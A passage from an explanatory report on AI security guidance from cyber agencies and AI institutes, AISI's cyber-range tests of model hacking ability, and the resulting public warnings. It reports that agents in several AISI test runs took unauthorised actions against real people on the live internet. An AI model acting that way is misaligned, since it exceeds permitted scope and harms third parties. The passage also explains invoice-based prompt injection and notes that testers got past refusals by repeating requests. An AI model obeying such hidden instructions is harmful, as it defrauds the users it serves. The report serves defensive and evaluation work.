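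The control overlays are closer to a checklist. NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls, and federal agencies choose suitable controls from it for each system. An overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular use. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. A finished overlay could influence a federal agency more than joint guidance does, because the agency's security staff already have to work from the catalogue and document their choices.

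NIST's cyber security staff, not the US institute, have led both projects. The institute's duties include working with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, so it is well placed to contribute test results. But sharing a parent body with the cyber security staff is weak evidence that the institute shaped either document.

### One attack, five sets of advice

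The advice on indirect prompt injection shows how the guidance has developed. In this kind of attack, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read. Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and enters them in the payment system. An attacker sends an invoice containing an instruction, in tiny white text, to change the supplier's bank account number. A clerk who opens the invoice sees nothing unusual, but the assistant reads the instruction and may follow it.

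The 2023 guidelines note that prompt injection can make an AI system behave in unintended ways. The agencies advise developers to check and clean incoming data, restrict the actions the system can trigger and give it as little access as possible. For the invoice assistant, that could mean a filter for hidden text and no permission to change bank details.

The 2024 deployment guidance also asks the company running the assistant to check all input for attacks such as prompt injection. It recommends logging inputs and outputs and setting automatic alerts. The log would help investigators find the invoice that caused the fraud, though it would not prevent the fraud. The company should also be able to cut off all incoming connections to the model in a serious incident.

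The 2025 data guidance offers little help against prompt injection, which its ten practices do not mention. Removing poisoned material from training data cannot stop a malicious line in an invoice that arrives a year after training. A digital signature or hash can show that nobody altered the file on its way to the company, but the attacker wrote the line before sending the file.

The British code and EN 304 223 treat indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Besides limiting permissions, the code requires a developer that cannot resolve a threat to tell the operator, and the operator to tell users. An accounts department using an AI assistant, for example, would then know that the assistant might follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

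The 2026 guidance on agents describes the most detailed defences. It recommends that developers rank instructions clearly, so that the company's rules outrank anything in an invoice, and add filters for malicious instructions. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, which would include a change of bank details. The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check each new task against company policy. This could catch some attacks, but if the second agent also reads the invoice, the same hidden text might fool it.

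All of these documents except the data guidance recommend some form of input checking, a method from traditional software that works less well for language models. A programmer can mark a customer's name as data, so that a database never runs it as a command, but there is no equally reliable way to do this for a language model. The six agencies acknowledge this limitation in the 2026 guidance, writing that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

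Limiting what the assistant can do is therefore more dependable than trying to recognise every bad invoice. If it cannot change bank details without a clerk's approval, a successful injection produces a strange request instead of a stolen payment. The 2023 guidelines already contained the basic idea, and later documents mostly spelled out the permissions, the approvals and who has to arrange them.

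### Who writes the guidance and who supplies the evidence

The author lists suggest that the cyber security agencies own the joint guidance. The AI institutes may supply the evidence for it, but that is a guess.

| Document | Who led it | Who else signed or contributed | Named role for an AI institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for secure development, November 2023 | NCSC and CISA | 21 partner bodies signed, and 17 companies and research groups contributed | None |
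| Guidance on deployment, April 2024 | NSA | CISA, the FBI, and the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies | None |
| UK code of practice, January 2025 | DSIT | NCSC | None, although DSIT then housed AISI |
| Guidance on data security, May 2025 | NSA | CISA, the FBI, and the Australian, British and New Zealand agencies | None |
| EN 304 223, December 2025 | ETSI | NCSC, DSIT, companies, academics and other standards bodies | None |
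| Guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Australian Cyber Security Centre | CISA, the NSA, and the British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies | None |
| Key practices for incidents in AI training, October 2026 | NIST, the NSA and CISA | The US institute took part through NIST | Co-author |

The agencies have good reasons to lead. They already advise the people who run networks, and the 2024 guidance ends with telephone numbers and email addresses for reporting incidents in several countries. In the 2026 guidance, the agencies argue that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems run on the same hardware and networks as other systems. If they are right, it makes sense for the same agencies to advise on AI security too.

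Japan fits this pattern less well. J-AISI wrote its own guide to red teaming, and the communications ministry used J-AISI's study of attacks on AI systems as reference material. The ministry's use of the study is a clearer example of an institute supplying evidence for official work than any in the American, Australian or British documents.

The evidence for the second half of the guess is much weaker in those countries. The 2024 guidance cites NIST's general framework for AI risks, Google, academic research and two widely used catalogues of attacks from the non-profits MITRE and OWASP, but no work by an AI institute. AISI was only a few months old then, which could explain the omission. But the May 2026 guidance on agents also includes nothing from an institute in its long list of further reading, although AISI and Gray Swan had by then completed their directly relevant exercise on vulnerabilities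 in AI agents.

The institutes may still have helped in private, since the NCSC says it works closely with AISI. Some of the 2026 advice on testing resembles the institutes' methods. For example, the agencies recommend finding out what an agent can do by letting it try a task several times and selecting the best result. They also warn that agents may behave differently during tests. But many companies and academics use these methods too, so the resemblance doesn't show where the advice came from.

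More input from the institutes would improve the guidance. The six agencies list dozens of practices for agents without estimating how much each one reduces the chance of a successful attack. A small company that can afford only three of them has to guess which three to choose. The agencies also write that gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, and they ask researchers to develop better methods. AISI and the US institute employ people to do this work. They could, for instance, test different defences on the same assistant with the same set of hidden instructions, and publish how many attacks each defence stopped.

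### Whether organisations follow the advice

The agencies' own publications contain much better evidence of support for the guidance than of its use. In DSIT's 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed its plan for a code and a standard, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The organisations that responded were probably more interested in AI security than most, and agreeing with a principle is easier than carrying it out.

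The number of signatories to joint guidance doesn't show how widely it is used. Estonia adopted ETSI's EN 304 223 as a national standard at the end of December 2025, and Slovenia published its own edition a week later. Companies in both countries can now refer to a national version, but neither publication shows that any company has changed how it builds or buys AI.

In the 2026 guidance, the agencies write that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Yet they recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This suggests that some of the organisations the guidance was meant for were already using agents for riskier or more sensitive work when it appeared. To follow the guidance, they would have to withdraw agents from that work, which is harder than declining to introduce them.

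Hall expects training, workshops and formal assessments to help spread EN 304 223. Regular audits against the standard would eventually show how many organisations meet it and where they fall short. Until then, buyers can ask suppliers for evidence of compliance. A supplier that follows the code should be able to produce a threat model, the results of its security tests and a list of everything its AI system has permission to do.

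## Designing and running tests of AI hacking ability

Joint guidance contains few measurements, but AI institutes exist largely to make them. AISI's tests of hacking ability are the best documented, because the US institute has stopped publishing reports on leading models and the NSA's benchmark is classified. AISI uses short tasks to measure single skills, such as finding a flaw in a web application, and cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The NCSC helped with the hardest of these ranges, Zero Energy, which two OpenAI models solved the first time AISI used it.

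### From a threat to a network

A test starts with a threat model. If testers are worried about a criminal stealing research from a company, they need a network like that company's and a task that gives the model the criminal's goal. AISI's early tests were mostly capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters. Public hacking competitions offer many such tasks, along with records of how long human players took. But players often post their solutions online, so a model may have seen them during training. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about his work there, Ghanem (2025) said that AISI also commissioned its own tasks because it knew better than competition organisers which risks it wanted to study.

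Ghanem found capture-the-flag tasks unrealistic. They usually run on Linux servers, although company networks are full of Windows machines. Every machine can typically reach every other, so the attacker has little to explore and meets few false leads. Hardly any task includes a monitoring system that could catch the attacker, although avoiding detection was probably the first ability Ghanem would want to check.

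To build a more realistic range, AISI runs many virtual machines (simulated computers) on a few powerful servers. Its engineers can then mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network and leave consistent clues, such as a document on one machine that describes the layout of another part of the network. Ghanem said that AISI had found few suitable ranges elsewhere, partly because the people with the skills to build them were busy defending real systems. AISI therefore brought in outside help. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the American security company SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the company for its expertise in designing and building earlier ranges.

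The NCSC contributes most clearly by helping to review a range's design. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC helped review Zero Energy's security architecture. A reviewer who knows real networks can spot mistakes that would make a range too easy, such as an administrator's password left on an ordinary office computer. News accounts of Zero Energy do not cover whether the NCSC also helped with the threat model, or what its reviewers recommended.

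### Access to the model and the rules of the test

The developer then has to supply the model, usually for a short time. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI published its safety document for the model on November 17. Ghanem said AISI decided early on to automate its tests partly because testing windows were short.

For hacking tests, developers let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block requests for help with attacks. The two sides also need to agree on what the model may do. When OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its rules for outside testers, it listed several points to agree on, including the scope of the test, internet access, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping.

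OpenAI began that review after two testing partners, one of them AISI, reported incidents. In July 2026, AISI ran a range challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, but had not told them to use it only for that. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to the agent unless it went out of bounds. AISI found no evidence that the unauthorised actions caused harm.

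AISI staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run and more checks that a model can solve each task in the intended way. The models had no internet access on Zero Energy.

### Runs, scores and publication

During a run, a program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the attacking machine and returns the results. The model keeps going until it reaches the goal or runs out of its budget, which testers usually set in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its earlier ranges, and the best models' scores were still rising at that limit. A failure can therefore mean either that the model couldn't do the task or that it ran out of tokens.

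The number of runs varies from test to test. Most results in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* are based on ten runs per task for each model.

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because a computer only has to compare two strings, but ranges need finer scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one AISI range, The Last Ones, whose 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones so that testers can give a model partial credit. Testers also examine the record of each run to see where the model got stuck. Ghanem pointed out that defenders could use these records to learn to recognise an AI agent's behaviour on their own networks, which would make the records useful to the NCSC too.

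Finally, AISI decides what to publish. It leaves out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but it released a technical report on Zero Energy on December 1, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. At this stage, the NCSC also turns AISI's findings into advice for organisations. After Zero Energy, it urged them to reconsider their risk assessments.

### Time horizons

AISI combines the results of its short tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate. The length is the time a human expert would need, and the model itself might take more or less. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80%. It estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would reach that rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

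To calculate a model's time horizon, AISI starts by working out how long each task takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It then measures how often the model succeeds at tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which its success rate would be 80%. AISI also fits an exponential curve to the best models' time horizons over time to estimate how quickly they double.

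If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which gives a yearly growth factor of about 2.8. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which gives a factor of about 5.9. At the slower rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would reach about 45 minutes after one year and just over two hours after two. At the faster rate, it would reach about 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two.

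The two estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The newer one covers only the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AISI's chart for the eight-month estimate goes back to early 2023, so it includes earlier years when progress was slower. Progress does seem to have sped up, but the two estimates alone aren't enough to tell when or by how much, and they don't mean that its speed suddenly doubled over the winter.

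The 4.7-month estimate also rests on few models. AISI recalculated it leaving out one model at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of between 7.6 and 5.3 times a year, so no single model is responsible for the trend. Results from METR, a non-profit research group that measures time horizons for software work, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

A bigger problem is that AISI has too few hard tasks. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Both models were well above the earlier trend, but AISI cannot use tasks this short to tell whether a model's horizon is 20 hours or 200. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate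 a horizon at all. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but it makes the newest ones look weaker than they are.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Ranges are harder than short tasks because one mistake can block the steps that follow. The range called The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model must reach a protected database and steal sensitive data from it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The designers planted weaknesses that form a complete route to the data.

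In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later also completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

The same version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. AISI could tell this only because it had recorded where the model stopped.

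Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, so at least one model had now completed each of AISI's ranges. The improvement on The Last Ones is fairly weak evidence of greater ability, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance almost one time in five. The first success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions with the same name, which is a good reason for agreements with developers to cover access after release as well as before.

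Neither range had defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next range without deliberately leaving a route for attackers. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a path through a network that experts designed and reviewed with security in mind. This makes a success more impressive, but a failure is harder to interpret because there might be no way in.

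Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy, which AISI built with SpecterOps, took five months to design, build and secure. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separately managed areas for office work, administration and research. Administrators have a dedicated computer for sensitive tasks, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines monitors them for malicious activity.

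Each model started on an attacker's machine connected to the network but had no user account on that network. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area and prove it by retrieving a password record for the main administrator account. AISI gave it this goal and no further help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
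| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even so, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer models is very large for a few months of development.

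GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less. Its median run cost about $11 an hour, so money would hardly limit an attacker who had the model without its safeguards. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. News reports often led with that run, although a typical run took almost three times as long. Some also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. As Thesis9 noted, that compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

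AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where a model could get far by applying known techniques in the right order. This may matter more to defenders than the speed, because defences built to detect known techniques may miss one that a model has just worked out.

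### How much twelve successes can prove

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of AISI's runs on Zero Energy, but it might not always succeed. If its true success rate were 90%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would still be 0.9^12, or about 28%.

Statisticians deal with this by finding the lowest true success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data. A common choice is the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time, called the one-sided 95% lower bound. For twelve runs, solving p^12 = 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's eleven completed runs gives about 76%. If AISI had counted the interrupted run as a failure, the bound would fall to about 66%.

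The difference between a 78% and a 100% success rate hardly matters to a defender, because an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again for another $168, unless someone has noticed that attempt.

The calculation also applies only to this network, because all the runs attacked the same machines with the same settings. They are good evidence that the model can reliably get through Zero Energy, but the result may not hold for a company with different software and different mistakes. AISI would learn more about other companies from one run on each of twelve networks than from twelve runs on one, though at five months per network, testing a model that way would be slow.

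### What made Zero Energy easier than a real target

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user of GPT-6.2 Astra could do. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber security help and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. The results are closer to what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model.

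A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI described the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a foothold inside. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could break in from outside. Attackers often gain a foothold by other means, such as a fraudulent email, so AISI's earlier ranges deliberately gave models initial access. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to separately test models starting from outside and from inside the network.

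The software on the machines could block some malicious activity, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding. In a real company, a security team that noticed the attack in its third hour could disconnect the affected machines with 12 hours of a median run still left. AISI did not test whether the models could have avoided detection.

Results from another evaluator suggest that GPT-6 Astra might have done much worse on a range with active defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 52% on short tasks that test evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that simulate attacks on networks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. If Irregular's tasks are a fair guide, GPT-6 Astra was no better at staying hidden than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed Zero Energy completely.

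Other limits came from the technology and the choice of target. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The systems also lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Their absence gives an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit but also less to search through, and it is hard to know which effect is larger.

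Some of AISI's choices made the test harder. The models had no internet access and no human to guide them, and a better scaffold or a larger budget could have improved their results. AISI therefore called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do on Zero Energy, but it is less convincing for real attacks, because the lack of defenders and the misconfigured router both made the test easier.

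OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber security under its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said that its test results supported the rating, particularly on the second condition.

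Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, concluding that attackers could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk, but it did not see successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The disagreement may come from different definitions of "hardened". Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but many specialists would not call it fully hardened because it had no security team and one important protection was turned off. A shared definition would help the NCSC in particular, because organisations need to know which defences a model has defeated to judge whether their own are good enough.

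### How far open-weight models lag

Tests without safeguards are especially relevant to open-weight models, because attackers can download these models and remove their refusals. AISI therefore measures how long open models take to match the best closed ones, which run only on systems the developer controls.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models' lag behind the frontier at 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The strongest open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

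The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the short tasks. On the range, The Last Ones, it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether an open model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. An attacker might overcome the second problem more easily, for instance by having a person take over the planning.

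Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a short task, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The open models were also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Claude, so a weaker model could still be dangerous if the attacker needed only occasional successes and nobody was watching for the failed attempts.

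Defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have to prepare. If the same lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open model with similar hacking ability could appear between March and June 2027. A hospital that plans its computer purchases once a year might not replace a vulnerable system in that time. But the estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also thought it had slightly underestimated what the open models could do.

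### Tests shared between countries

Institutes can check one another's results by testing the same model. AISI and the US institute first did this with an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They published the results in November 2024, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The next month they published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which covered its abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

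For o1, each institute ran its own tests in all three areas, and both compared the model with the same older models. Scores from different tasks are hard to compare, but if both institutes find that a new model is only slightly better than its predecessor, they have good reason to believe it. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the model's public release.

NIST describes the testers as engineers, scientists and subject specialists from the two institutes' staff. It does not mention the NCSC, the NSA or CISA, although a few weeks earlier the US institute had announced its TRAINS taskforce, which included the NSA and CISA. The agencies may have given advice in private.

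In 2025, a larger group took part in the international network of institutes' third exercise, which was on AI agents. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the United Kingdom, France, the European Commission, Canada, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan as participants. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led on cyber security. The participants wanted to agree on good ways to test agents, which have more ways to fail than chatbots. Two institutes could get different results from the same agent because one gave it more time or better tools.

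Only some of the members ran the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that the AI Office was one of three that did. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources named four organisations that contributed technical work for Australia: Data61 (part of the national science agency, CSIRO), the Gradient Institute, the company Mileva Security Labs, and an AI institute at the University of New South Wales. The Australian Cyber Security Centre was not among them, although it led the joint guidance on securing AI agents less than a year later. France may have come closest to including a cyber security agency, because ANSSI belongs to its institute, INESIA. However, AISI's list names only the country.

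AISI signed an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute on May 25, 2026. The British government's announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, says the two will share information about frontier AI, including how people could use it for cyber attacks and defence. They will also do research, develop good practice for evaluations, and possibly exchange staff. The announcement gives no role to the NCSC or the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and it doesn't commit either institute to testing a particular model.

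Britain and Australia now have a partnership between their AI institutes as well as one between their cyber security agencies, which already write guidance together. A test result from Australia's institute could reach the NCSC through AISI or the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Including both agencies in a joint test from the start would avoid the delay of passing results through a third organisation. The agencies could also help choose a network that both countries want to protect, such as a water company's control system, instead of leaving each institute to build its own.

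## Turning test results into public warnings

AISI can report that a model broke into a simulated network, but a hospital needs to know how to protect its own network. To turn the result into advice, NCSC staff have to judge which defences the model defeated, how many British organisations have no better defences, and when criminals will have an equally capable model. AISI's test mainly helps answer the first question. For the other two, the NCSC relies on its knowledge of real networks and on estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

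After the test on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the NCSC advised organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing system whose maker no longer supplies security fixes, such as an old hospital booking server. The range contained no such systems, but the NCSC presumably reasoned that a model that can get through a network secured by experts would have little trouble with a server nobody maintains.

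### The spring posts and the April letter

In spring 2026, AISI published research in which AI agents made rapid progress on realistic attacks. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* then introduced a joint post with the NCSC on how defenders could use the same abilities. AI could help them remove weaknesses from their systems, detect and investigate intrusions, and respond to attacks automatically. AISI and the NCSC wanted organisations to start preparing immediately so that defenders would keep an advantage as models improved.

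Public warnings became more urgent after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On April 15 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They argued that the most serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and that new models could now do some of the work that had required their skills.

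The evidence came from AISI. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at attack than any earlier model it had tested, and that capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. The four-month figure appears to be rounded down from AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth from just under sixfold a year to eightfold.

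Despite the dramatic evidence, ministers recommended the same steps as for ordinary cyber threats: involve the board, obtain Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certificate for basic protections) and sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service. Cyber Exchange's *AI cyber threats* (2026) shows that the government directed larger firms to its code of practice on cyber governance and smaller ones to NCSC material. Neither summary gives a deadline for any of these steps.

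Other organisations then passed the message on. The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about AISI's evaluation. Ofcom called Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than earlier models, while techUK had written "substantially". AISI's results fit techUK's word better, since Mythos was the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones. Bira, a trade body for independent shops, told its members that even small high street retailers needed to act now. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* recommended, among other things, a tested incident response plan.

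Each retelling can overstate or understate a measured result. A company that received both the techUK summary and the Ofcom letter would have had trouble telling how big the change was.

### The June statement and the trouble with automated defence

In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. It forecast that the change would come soon: "The timeline is not years, it is months." In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the nature of this transformation remained unclear.

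One member's own advice gives a better idea of what a manager could do. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* suggests that senior leaders ask their security staff how they find and manage vulnerabilities, and whether that process has to change if AI products uncover many more. A hospital director can ask this without technical knowledge, and even a vague answer would be informative.

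By September the NCSC was also less hopeful about one of the uses in the spring post. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, wrote that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal because its exploit either works or fails. Defensive work often lacks such a signal, and it happens on live systems, where a fix can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, for example by taking down the staff's remote access.

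Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, and that making autonomous responses safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem. He suggested starting with low-risk tasks, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. For anything riskier, he said organisations should consider how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, and whether they can predict and reverse the result. Meanwhile, they should keep improving their security "the traditional way".

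### What attackers were doing in autumn 2026

Software makers issued fixes at record rates after the June statement, but Martin reported in September that attacks had not risen comparably. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned at the launch of its annual review on November 3 that Britain faced the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Officials pointed to the surge in newly found vulnerabilities, including more than a thousand that the Linux kernel project had fixed in one month. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

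Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible if AI-assisted attacks increased while the total hardly changed, or if the NCSC finished its review before the pattern was clear.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the November report, which Chismon wrote with an NCSC incident handler and a data scientist. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally built for red teaming that direct a model through the stages of a break-in. They combined these with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

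The frameworks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them, and they learned from failed attempts immediately. However, they exploited no new kinds of weakness and used tools already available to a typical attacker. A forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for further activity by agents or people.

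The NCSC wrote that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

Unlike range tests, this evidence covers only attacks that somebody notices and reports to the NCSC, so easily detected attacks are bound to be overrepresented. A stealthy intruder who used a better model in October might not appear in any report until the following year. Neither Martin nor Faisal gives a number for the rise, so it is also hard to say whether AI-assisted attacks grew by a third or tenfold.

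The field reports and the Zero Energy results describe different attackers and targets, which helps explain why the NCSC saw only old techniques while AISI watched models work out new ones. Criminals with cheap models were looking for organisations that had left something open, and had no reason to invent a technique when an exposed password would do. AISI gave the best available models a network without an obvious opening. Even strong models tend to take the easy route when there is one. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

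### How a threat assessment differs from a test

The NCSC also publishes formal threat assessments, which estimate what attackers will do over the next few years. AISI's tests instead measure what a particular model does under conditions the testers choose, and another team with the same model and range could repeat them. The NCSC's assessment *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Outsiders cannot check the classified intelligence, but it may reveal what a foreign intelligence service plans to do with a model, which tests on a range cannot measure.

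Assessments express probability in fixed terms from a yardstick used across British government intelligence. "Almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, "likely" 55 to 75%, a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "unlikely" 25 to 35%, and a "remote chance" at most 5%. Without such a scale, one reader might take "likely" to mean just over half and another to mean nearly certain. An event rated "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the analysts were wrong.

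NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the next two years and explicitly assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. NCSC analysts expected AI to help most with fraudulent messages and other ways of deceiving people. For lateral movement, or moving between machines inside a network, they expected minimal help for skilled attackers and none for novices. About three months after the two years ended, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a task that depends on lateral movement. The forecast may well have held for its period, but an organisation still planning around it in the spring of 2026 would have been badly out of date.

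NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, contains judgements that are easier to compare with the events of 2026.

| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Probability | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases attacks by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones | Highly likely | Supported by the NCSC's November report |
| AI tools for intrusion spread to more states, criminals and other groups | Highly likely | Supported by the use of Artex and similar frameworks |
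| Skilled attackers use AI automation to help avoid detection | Highly likely | Not yet visible, since the reported attacks were noisy |
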